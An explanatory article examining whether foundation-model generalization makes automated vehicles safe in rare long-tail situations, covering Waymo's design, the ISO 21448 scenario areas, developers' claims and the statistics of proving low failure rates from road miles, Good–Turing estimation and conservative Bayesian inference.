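# Does Foundation-Model Generalization Make Self-Driving Safe in Rare Situations? How the Claim Can Be Verified

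## The claim and the automotive terms needed to test it

An automated vehicle senses the road and steers, brakes and accelerates by itself. Most of what it meets is ordinary traffic. The rest is what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together come up often enough to matter for safety. Older driving software handled the long tail poorly because engineers had to foresee a situation before they could write a rule or collect training examples for it. Several developers now build their systems around foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. These developers say that the models generalize, meaning that they behave correctly in situations that differ from those in the training data. If they are right, a car can deal safely with events it was never trained or tested on.

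In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, which carries passengers in driverless cars, gives the example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead with clear lanes around it. A careful human driver would stop well short or turn around, but an automated vehicle's response depends on how its makers built it.

In early self-driving systems, a programmer decided what the software would store about each object. For a vehicle, that might be its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on, an example from Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. That list doesn't include fire, so unless somebody had thought of burning cars and added both a category and a rule for them, the software would record one stationary vehicle and one free lane, and its planner would drive past. When a system includes a foundation model, that model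 has been trained on a great many pictures and texts, presumably including burning cars and advice to keep away from them. Waymo says the model can send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around.

Waymo gives this as an illustration and doesn't report how often the signal appears when it should. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, shows a model answering a question about a road scene by advising an alternate route. That is a little closer to evidence, though a sentence of advice is still some way from a steering command. A hand-built system with a good rule for fires might do just as well here, but the argument for foundation models rests on scenes for which nobody has written a rule.

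### What the foundation model does in the vehicle

Waymo has published an outline of its design, which has three main networks. One of them, the sensor-fusion encoder, combines camera, radar and lidar readings over time (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). It outputs a list of objects and their positions, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode learned information no engineer specified. The encoder is designed to be fast and precise. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave Understanding AI the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where milliseconds matter.

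The driving vision-language model, or driving VLM, runs alongside the encoder and works on images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on driving data. This is the network that would have to recognize that the car ahead is burning. Both networks feed a world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the vehicle. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists text prompts and the vehicle's own recent history among the inputs, and written rationales among the outputs.

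Waymo has the VLM, which has the broadest knowledge in the system, advise while faster parts react, because a VLM alone drives badly. An earlier Waymo research model called EMMA, also built on Gemini, planned paths directly from camera images, but Waymo reported that its spatial reasoning was weak and that it needed a lot of computing power. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) still describes VLMs on their own as too slow for real-time control and without enough spatial awareness.

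The full-size networks never ride in the car. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models and then distils them, which means training smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers put out. The students keep the same structure and run on board. For rare scenes this step deserves more attention than it usually gets. Whatever the teacher picked up about burning cars, the vehicle has only as much of it as survived the transfer. Waymo says that distillation retains the large models' superior performance, but gives no figures for rare scenes in particular. (It adapts the same foundation model into a simulator and an automated critic, which it uses to train and grade the driver.)

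A separate onboard layer, itself partly AI, then checks every path that the driving model proposes. According to Waymo, it compares the path with hard physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. In the burning car example, such a check could well approve a path through the open lane, because the path hits nothing, breaks no traffic law and stays within the tyres' grip. Waymo says the layer also draws on reasoning inspired by generative AI, which might lead it to reject the path. Going by the published description, though, the layer is better at catching paths that are geometrically or legally wrong than paths that are wrong because of what an object means, which are the cases Waymo added the VLM to handle.

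A pure end-to-end design omits most of this. One network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands or a path, with no list of objects in between. The term "end-to-end" causes some confusion because Waymo also trains its system end to end, using errors in the final path to adjust all three networks. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that the term refers to how a system is trained, not how many parts it has.

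The intermediate outputs matter most for verification, because engineers who know what was in a scene can compare it with the encoder's list of objects and see what is missing. With a single network, they can check only the resulting motion, which may be correct for the wrong reason. For example, a car might slow near a fire because smoke degraded the camera image, and then fail to slow when the wind blows the smoke the other way. Understanding AI suggests, however, that both camps overstate the difference. Without the sensor-fusion encoder, Waymo's design looks much like Tesla's or Wayve's, while Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which the company has published little.

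### How the safety standard sorts scenarios

In the burning-car scene, every sensor works and every line of code runs as written. ISO 26262, long the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't cover a scene like this. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addressed such cases in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design or performance is not good enough. ISO says these hazards are particularly relevant to machine learning.

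The standard's basic term is functional insufficiency, which has two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked the system to do. ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out. The old software with no category for fire has the same defect. A performance insufficiency is a shortfall in how well the system does what the designers asked for, such as a VLM that recognizes flames at night but misses them in low sun. Either kind can have no effect for years, until a triggering condition, meaning a specific circumstance in a scenario, leads to dangerous behaviour. Here, the triggering condition is the burning vehicle.

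Developers can reduce the problem by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. For example, a company that doesn't trust its cars in snow can keep them out of it. But narrowing the ODD does little about much of the long tail, because rare events such as vehicle fires can happen on any road in any weather.

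ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios inside the ODD by whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas, and the table adds examples.

| Area | Scenario | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A stalled car that the vehicle has passed safely in many tests |
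| 2 | Known, hazardous | A burning car, after engineers have found that the software drives right past it |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The same burning car, before anyone at the company has thought of it |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A scene on nobody's list that the vehicle would handle correctly |

"Known" refers to what the developers have identified, whether or not it was in the model's training data. A VLM's training data may include many photographs of burning cars even if its developers have never considered that scene. It may also contain no examples of a scene they have studied for months.

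This makes generalization hard to verify. In ordinary safety work, engineers discover a scenario in Area 3, which moves it to Area 2, and then change the system until the scenario belongs in Area 1. Each step leaves a record. A model that generalizes well moves scenarios directly from Area 3 to Area 4. The vehicle would now behave correctly in them, but nobody has seen it do so or knows that the scenarios exist. The benefit may be real and large, but there is no record of it until a car encounters one of these scenarios.

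Nobody expects Area 3 to be empty. The German standards association ASAM, in *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary it wrote before the final text appeared, gives the aim as making the likelihood of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios sufficiently low. The quantity at stake is residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, and the developer has to compare it with a stated acceptance criterion. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish the risk a system poses in one scenario (microscopic) from the average risk it poses to society, such as its rate of fatal accidents (macroscopic). One simple way to connect the two is

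R = Σ f(s) · h(s)

where f(s) is how often the vehicle meets scenario s per kilometre, h(s) is the harm to expect each time it does, and the sum runs over every scenario in all four areas. For scenarios in Area 3, nobody has a list to sum over.

An acceptance criterion sets a maximum for R or for part of it. Betschinske and colleagues work through ISO's example of automatic emergency braking, a driver aid that can cause a rear-end collision by braking for something that is not there. The criterion requires that unintended braking be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. To quantify this, the developer divides the distance that all vehicles travel in a year, M, by the number of rear-end collisions that year, A. The result, B = M/A, is the average distance between such collisions, and a safety factor can make the target stricter. This example covers only one hazardous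 behaviour. The developer has to repeat the procedure for each one it identifies, and a foundation model that does all the driving can produce hazardous behaviour in a great many ways.

### What the developers say

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, makes the claim for Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models (VLAs). VLAs take in images and text and output a planned path, and Alpamayo models also output written reasoning. In its January announcement, NVIDIA (2026) said that the models can "think through novel or rare scenarios step by step". Chief executive Jensen Huang said that Alpamayo lets vehicles reason through rare scenarios and "drive safely in complex environments". An S&P Global analyst used the boldest wording in the announcement, describing safe decisions "even in scenarios not previously encountered". In the legal notice, NVIDIA classes the statement about rare scenarios and safe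 driving as forward-looking, meaning that actual results could differ materially.

NVIDIA's researchers were more guarded. Their 2025 paper, *Alpamayo-R1*, has "generalizable autonomous driving in the long tail" in its title, but it concedes at the outset that end-to-end systems remain brittle in rare, safety-critical scenes, where training examples are sparse. It presents written causal reasoning as the remedy and reports gains over a version of the model without it. In August 2026 NVIDIA made a modest, testable claim about a successor three times the size, Alpamayo 2 Super, saying that the added capacity helps it "better generalize reasoning from sparse examples". Like Waymo's teacher models, the large Alpamayo models run in the cloud, and developers distil them into smaller ones for the car.

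Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, uses the strongest language. It states on its website that systems "must handle every possible road scenario", including those a truck has never met in training or testing. Waabi sets this as a requirement, and on the same page it also calls for comprehensive safety cases before deployment. In June, Waabi (2026) reported a narrower achievement, in which software trained to drive a Peterbilt truck drove a Volvo truck with different sensors and controls on highways and city streets. The software did this "zero-shot", meaning with no new data and no fine-tuning for the new vehicle.

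The British company Wayve makes a similar case about places. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that Wayve took one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. Its test fleet had never driven in 62% of them. The company had only sparse data from partners for 47% of the cities, and no data for 14%, about a dozen cities. A human supervised all of the driving, which totaled more than 10,000 hours. By February 2026 the count had passed 500 cities, according to an announcement published by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, treats unfamiliar situations as the central question, and said in Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* that no known technology deals with them better than deep learning. Even if that is true, deep learning may not deal with them well enough for a driverless car.

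Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has said that the company gave up its modular software partly because human values were so difficult to write into code. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Shrugs Off Nvidia’s Alpamayo Hype, Says Tesla Is Already There* reports that when NVIDIA unveiled Alpamayo, Elon Musk replied that Tesla was already doing exactly that, and that NVIDIA would find it easy to reach 99% but "super hard to solve the long tail".

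Waymo says that its VLM helps the car in situations "far outside its standard training data", but it rejects a pure end-to-end design. In the same list of lessons, it says that nobody can build trust with a black box and that finding every edge case on the road is impossible. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that the company had found pure end-to-end designs not safe enough for an operation as large as its own. He explained that even the largest models still hallucinate, which in a car means acting on something that is not there, and that a car offers no chance to refresh and try again. Axios observed that the safety standards Waymo wants for the whole industry also favour the company with the longest head start. But Motional, another developer, has a similar concern. It sees promise in general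 end-to-end designs but warns that some lack the intermediate guardrails needed before the human can leave the driver's seat.

### Four versions of the claim

"Generalization" can refer to at least four different claims, and these statements do not all make the same one. A developer can establish the weaker claims without coming close to establishing the stronger ones.

The weakest version of the claim is that a foundation model performs better on average in rare scenes than the system it replaces. NVIDIA's paper argues for this version. Testing it requires collecting rare scenes, running both systems on them and comparing the scores. In terms of the formula, such a test estimates h(s) only for the collected scenes, which are already known. A better average can also hide new dangers. Suppose the old system mishandles 40 scenes out of 100 and the new one mishandles 25. The new system is clearly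 better on average, but if the old one handled 5 of those 25 scenes correctly, the replacement has introduced five new failures.

Transfer to new cities and new vehicles is a broader claim, and Wayve and Waabi have the most evidence for it. Testing it requires driving in places or on vehicles that are demonstrably absent from the training data, with a full log of when a human stepped in. Wayve's figures partly meet the first condition. Waabi reports in its announcement that no human intervened, but gives no distance. Cities differ mostly in ordinary features of driving, such as road layouts, signs and local habits. Wayve's ten thousand hours over 90 cities comes to about 110 hours in each, enough to meet plenty of unfamiliar junctions but quite possibly no burning cars. A system could therefore transfer very well and still fail in the same rare situations in every city.

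A third claim is that foundation models leave fewer unknown hazardous scenarios (a smaller Area 3). None of the developers puts it in those terms, but it is the natural reading of their claim to handle things nobody has seen before. To support it, a developer would have to test the old and new systems on comparable amounts of driving that was not selected for familiarity, and count the hazardous behaviours nobody had already identified. A low count is encouraging only if the search was good enough to find such behaviours.

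The count also has to include hazards that the new model creates. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems*, expect foundation models to help in unseen situations but also describe how they could fail there. A model that hallucinates an object may brake or swerve unnecessarily, and one whose training data lacked accident aftermaths or extreme weather may misread them on the road. The second failure is the old long-tail problem in a larger model. Risk also depends on how often the scenarios in Area 3 occur, not only on how many there are, so removing a thousand freak events may reduce it less than removing one that happens every week.

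The strongest claim is that residual risk is low enough to release the vehicle without finding those scenarios one by one. Every company that runs driverless cars relies on some form of this claim, including Waymo, which says nobody can find every edge case. Waymo supports it by citing its range of sensors, its path-checking layer, its evaluation process and more than 200 million driverless miles, with the foundation model as one part among several. In their public statements, Waabi and NVIDIA rely much more on the model's ability to reason about unfamiliar situations.

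Supporting this claim requires an upper limit on R that includes Area 3's contribution and falls below an acceptance criterion. It also requires a safety case, which connects that limit to the particular software in the car and the ODD in which it will drive. For the unknown part of the risk, ISO recommends exploring real-world scenarios and testing fleets over long periods, according to Betschinske and colleagues' summary of the standard. The standard also requires monitoring after release, partly to check whether the developer's estimate of residual risk was accurate.

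## What statistics demand of a claim about rare failures

Ordinary driving can provide the upper limit on total risk that the strongest version of the claim requires. A vehicle that drives far enough on public roads meets hazards in roughly the proportions in which they occur, including hazards nobody has listed, so its record also reflects Area 3. The difficulty is that the vehicle has to drive a very long distance.

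### Miles without a failure

Suppose deaths occur at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The number of deaths in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. The probability of a clean record is

P(no deaths in n miles) = e^(−λn)

A developer who wants to show that the rate is below λ has to drive until a vehicle exactly at that rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting so far without a death. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the distance for 95% confidence:

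n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for the United States in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so λ is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person does, the required distance under the same model rises to about 435 million miles.

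The 95% means that a vehicle worse than the limit would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). It is not the probability that the vehicle meets the limit. That probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to measure its failure rate, or to show that it does better than human drivers. The table gives their results at 95% confidence.

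| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

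Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which a fleet as safe as human drivers would accumulate in 8.8 billion miles. The 11 billion miles in the bottom row give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. With 5 billion, it would miss the improvement half the time. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The human benchmark also changes over time. In 1994 the American rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

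Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and has since passed 200 million. For one company, 275 million miles is no longer an unrealistic distance, though 11 billion still is.

A record of 275 million clean miles is equally strong evidence for a foundation-model driver and a rule-based one. It also puts a limit only on the overall risk. A car could drive straight past every burning vehicle it met and still pass the test, as long as burning vehicles were rare enough or the mistake usually did no harm. Mileage can therefore support a claim about residual risk without showing that the system handles any particular rare situation.

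### Older limits from aircraft software

Aviation engineers had already met the same obstacle, and two papers described it in 1993. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) regrets that Kalra and Paddock cite neither paper.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000. The American road death rate is a looser target. At 25 miles per hour, it is about one death in 3.7 million hours, roughly 2,700 times as frequent, so a large fleet may be able to test for it.

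Butler and Finelli also checked whether data from debugging could shorten the testing. A reliability growth model estimates the current version's failure rate by extrapolating from the bugs that engineers have already removed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

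Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and engineers remove them, which leaves the faults that rarely show up. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In their data from a command-and-control system, testing had taken 22 times the mean time to failure when that mean reached 289 units, and 70 times when it reached 1,054 units. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the earlier record does not limit how bad that fault might be.

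Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for how much a failure-free record shows. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failure should put the probability that it survives a further time t at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 275 million clean miles, the chance that the next 275 million are also clean is one half. A stronger claim requires other evidence. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they stood by this but denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. How much one can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

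### The heavy tail

In Littlewood and Strigini's account, the program contains a finite number of rare faults. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, focuses instead on surprises on the road. His post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that there may be so many different surprises that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing never makes the car acceptably safe.

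Koopman's slides *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) give the example of a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, testing reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from one million miles to 1.01 million.

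A similar illustration, with invented numbers, makes it possible to say exactly what generalization would have to achieve. Take two worlds in which a vehicle meets a situation it mishandles once every thousand miles:

- In the short-list world, there are a thousand types of hazard, and each occurs once per million miles.
- In the long-list world, there are a million types, and each occurs once per billion miles.

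The total rate is the same in both worlds, and a short drive would not tell them apart. Suppose the fleet drives 100 million miles and engineers permanently fix every type of hazard it meets. In the short-list world, the fleet meets each type 100 times on average. The chance that a given type stays hidden is e^(−100), so practically no risk remains. In the long-list world, the fleet meets each type 0.1 times on average. The chance that a given type stays hidden is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, so about 90% of the risk remains. After about 95,000 repairs, the average distance between hazards has risen only from 1,000 miles to 1,105.

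So far each repair has cured only the type that prompted it. Suppose instead that hazards come in families of g types, and that fixing one member fixes the whole family. The fleet now has g chances to discover each family, and the fraction of the original risk that remains after T miles is

e^(−gλT)

where λ is the rate of a single type. If one fix also cures nine relatives, g is 10 and about 37% of the risk remains. If it cures 99 relatives, almost nothing does.

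| World | What one fix cures | Repairs made in 100 million miles | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | The type itself | 1,000 | Practically none |
| Long list | The type itself | About 95,000 | About 90% |
| Long list | The type and 9 relatives | About 63,000 | About 37% |
| Long list | The type and 99 relatives | About 10,000 | About 0.005% |

Much of the disagreement between developers and Koopman comes down to g, how far a repair generalizes to other situations. Both sides can accept that the tail is long. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, goes further, arguing in *driving the long tail* that the tail dominates the safety risk.

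The argument for a large g is that a foundation model learns concepts. If engineers teach a car to keep its distance from a burning sedan, the car may well also keep its distance from a burning van or a burning rubbish skip, because the model already represents the fire common to these scenes. A hand-written rule for burning sedans would probably have a g close to 1.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives reasons to expect less of generalization. Many rare situations are unusual only in how they combine ordinary things. A person with a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign may be waiting to cross, and the car should go once the road is clear. If the pole is loose, the person holding it is directing traffic, and the car should stay where it is. The two scenes look alike but call for different behaviour, so a lesson from one could be wrong for the other.

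Koopman also notes that retraining on a known problem doesn't always fix it, and refers to a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. The model can include failed repairs. If each attempted repair works with probability q, and engineers try again whenever the hazard recurs, the fraction of the risk that remains becomes e^(−gqλT). With g at 10 and repairs that work half the time, about 61% of the risk remains instead of 37%. Mobileye describes a mechanism that could keep q low. In ordinary training, a scene that makes up a fraction p of the data contributes to the error being minimized only in proportion to p. Training therefore does very little to correct a rare failure, even though the car would repeat it every time the scene occurred.

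Broad pretraining can also lower the starting failure rate. If a foundation model already handles half the types on the long list before anyone drives a mile, the risk halves at once. The other half doesn't necessarily shrink any faster. Showing that a new model starts out better is valuable, but it isn't evidence of how far later repairs will generalize.

Nobody has measured how heavy the real tail is, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his own slide. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that if the tail is heavy and g is small, a developer could find it economically infeasible to discover enough unknown hazardous scenarios for ISO 21448, even when everything known about the vehicle suggests it is safe enough.

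### Measuring what has not turned up yet

After 100 million miles, the test log in the short-list world contains every type of hazard dozens of times, while in the long-list world nearly every type in the log appears exactly once. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, quantifies this difference.

A type with rate λᵢ has a probability of e^(−λᵢT) of staying hidden for T miles. The types still hidden at that point therefore have a combined expected rate of Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢT). The probability that a type turns up exactly once is λᵢTe^(−λᵢT). Adding these probabilities over all types gives the expected number of types that appear once, and dividing by T produces the same sum as before. So if f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once in the log,

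rate of meeting unseen types ≈ f₁ / T

In the long-list world, about 90,500 types appear once in 100 million miles, so the estimate is 0.0009 per mile, equal to the 90% of the risk that remains when repairs don't transfer. In the short-list world, the estimate is essentially zero. The method requires neither a list of unseen types nor a guess at their number, so it is one of the few ways to estimate Area 3.

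The estimate requires a careful log. Once engineers have fixed the car's response to a hazard, the car may handle it uneventfully the next time, and nobody records a second appearance. The type then stays in the log as a single sighting, and the estimate comes out too high. The estimate can also come out too low, which is more dangerous, because a car that misreads a scene without consequence may leave no entry, and the types logged once include only those that somebody noticed.

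The method also depends on what counts as a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the estimate to cover states that appear fewer than some chosen number of times, and applies it to data from motion sensors that people wear during activities such as walking and climbing stairs. A public dataset contained 14 states when only the activity was counted, 44 when the tilt of the sensor was added, and 78 when the vigor of the movement was added too. With finer divisions still, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. Driving has the same problem. The same log can seem to cover most situations if "vehicle fire" is one type, but almost none if fires are separated by vehicle, lighting and lane. A defensible division would group scenes that the system handles in the same way, but that requires already knowing how the system generalizes.

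Pal and colleagues split a model's overall accuracy into two parts, one for well-supported states and one for rare states. The share of rare states depends on the data and the world and is the same for any model, so a model that generalizes has to do well within those states. Suppose a fleet meets an unfamiliar type of situation once every 10,000 miles. Deaths in those situations stay within 1.09 per 100 million miles only if no more than about one in 9,200 of the situations ends in a death. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence takes about 27,500 unfamiliar situations without a death, and the fleet has to drive about 275 million miles to meet that many.

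This figure is the same as the original because the calculation is the same, only in different units. Good–Turing estimation shows how much of the driving depends on generalization, but it doesn't make the generalization easier to prove. Testing the system on unfamiliar situations at a faster rate than they occur on the road would make it easier, which is the purpose of accelerated testing in simulation.

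Good–Turing estimation and the mileage formula both assume that events are independent draws from a world that stays the same, and real traffic violates that assumption. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists events that reach a whole fleet at once, such as floods, blizzards, Halloween costumes and the change to daylight saving time. If a fleet drives 100 million miles in a year with one flood, it has a great deal of evidence about ordinary traffic but something closer to a single trial for floods. Good–Turing estimates can be off even when the draws are independent, and *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) works out the worst case for a given sample size and number of types. Knowing how often unseen types occur also doesn't tell us how much harm they do. They may be the deadliest, so Pal and colleagues also define a version of the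 estimate that weights each state by its consequences.

Koopman recommends tracking how often surprises occur but warns against concluding too much from a period without them. By the formula for failure-free miles, a million miles without a new type of hazard shows only that new types turn up less often than about three times per million miles. In Koopman's view, a developer at that point has found the hazards it can practically find and needs another plan for the rest.

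### Counting what the developer already knows

All these distances assume that the road test is the only evidence. Developers usually already have evidence from design reviews, simulation and tests of individual parts, which Bayesian inference can include. Before the road test, the assessor expresses their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the test results.

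Few people can honestly state a complete prior distribution for a new vehicle's death rate, and when a test contains few or no deaths, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, which a 2020 paper by Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues develops further.

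The assessor states only that, with confidence θ, the true rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. They also name a minimum rate that no vehicle could go below, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion about p, the limit the developer wants to prove.

For a test without failures, it is possible to see what this prior looks like. It puts the whole of θ exactly at ε, the rate at which a good vehicle looks least impressive. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where an unacceptable vehicle is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Each clean mile then shifts the odds slightly towards the good vehicle. The number of miles needed to reach 95% probability is

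n = ln[19(1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. Let p be the American death rate and ε one hundredth of it, which is one of the goals Zhao, Salako and colleagues mention. The miles needed then depend heavily on θ.

| Confidence before the test that the vehicle meets the goal (θ) | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 476 million |
| 50% | About 273 million |
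| 90% | About 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Strong prior confidence that the vehicle is safe enough cuts the required test distance by three-quarters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could reduce road testing to a feasible level. But an assessor who starts out only 50% confident needs almost as many miles as the classical calculation requires, and a sceptic needs more. An assessor who starts out 95% confident already believes the conclusion, so the road test is superfluous.

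A single death in testing raises the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with the classical figure of 435 million. This assumes a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, an example from the 2020 paper, and θ of 90%. After a death, the least favourable prior is one in which a good vehicle is practically perfect and would hardly ever kill anyone. Under that prior, the death is strong evidence that the vehicle was never good.

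Using a foundation model's generalization to justify θ is circular. An assessor might be 90% sure before the model drives because it was trained on data from across the internet and reasons about unfamiliar scenes. But if that confidence comes from believing that the model handles situations nobody has tested, the case for a shorter road test depends on the claim in doubt.

According to Zhao, Salako and colleagues, the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. It could also come from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults over long use. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown that an observer with no initial opinion about a development method, who sees it succeed n times out of n, should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability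 (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching even 90% takes eight successes and no failures. Here, a success would mean a driving system known to have met the goal ε, about one death in nine billion miles, and no system has driven enough miles to establish that.

The rule also requires the eight systems to resemble the ninth, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A new model with a different architecture and different training data may not belong to the same population.

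Simulation can also raise θ, as far as it covers the right scenes and reproduces them faithfully. The evidence is weaker when the simulator and the driver come from the same foundation model, as they do in Waymo's published design. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two models adapted from the same foundation model could easily share a blind spot, so the simulator might omit a scene that the driver would mishandle.

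None of this rules out a prior for generalization, but that prior has to rest on measurements. These could include how a model performs on types of hazard that an independent group kept out of both training and development, or how often fixing failures on one type also fixes failures on related types that the group named in advance. Such results would give an estimate of g and some grounds for θ. Estimating a rate of deaths per billion miles from a few thousand chosen scenes would still be a large extrapolation.

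### What an update or a new city does to old miles

The formulas apply only to one driver in one environment, but robotaxi companies change both. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists software updates and changes in environment among the threats to any mileage calculation, because either may invalidate past experience.

In the previous section's formula, R = Σ f(s) · h(s), an update changes h(s), the expected harm in each scenario. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to hand-written software affects only one function. They have no such assurance when they retrain a neural network, because retraining it to handle school buses may also change how the car behaves near fires. On the strictest reading, the count of failure-free miles therefore restarts at zero with every release.

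Suppose a fleet drives ten million miles between software releases and nobody dies. From those miles alone, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. Injuries are frequent enough that ten million miles without one would be more than enough to show a rate below the human one. A company that updates its software often can therefore keep its evidence on injuries fairly current, but its evidence on deaths comes mostly from software it no longer runs.

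Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest ways to keep counting some of the miles driven before a software change as evidence. One argument is that if the safety subsystem catches nearly all dangerous errors and doesn't change, the failure rate of the whole vehicle might stay roughly constant while the learned part evolves. They offer this as a first approximation, and they treat a thorough retraining as a real change, because the new model may make errors that the subsystem can't catch, such as driving past a burning car.

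For larger changes, the method replaces the single unknown failure rate with two, one before the change and one after. The assessor states what they can justify about how the two rates are related, such as their confidence that the new version is no worse, and the method again assumes the least favourable prior that fits. Miles driven before the change then count for the new version to the extent that someone has shown the two versions are related.

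The doubt accumulates over successive releases. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the original version met the limit, and 99% sure at each update that the new version is no worse than the last. After ten updates, the assessor's confidence that the current version meets the limit could be as low as 85%, and after thirty, as low as 65%. To restore it, the developer needs more fleet miles on recent software or better evidence about each change. Regression tests on known scenarios help, but they can't show that a new version still handles situations that nobody noticed the old one handling.

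Growth models are another way to use data that spans many versions. Zhao, Robu and Flynn fitted them to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, the times a human driver took over, and found that the models could be valuable for planning tests. The 2020 paper argues against basing safety decisions directly on such a trend.

When a car moves to a new city, its software stays the same but f(s), how often it meets each scenario, changes. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that nobody knew how to measure how much more one environment stresses software than another, or could therefore convert reliability in one into reliability in the other. An assessor who can justify saying that the new environment is less demanding can use that in Zhao, Salako and colleagues' paired rates.

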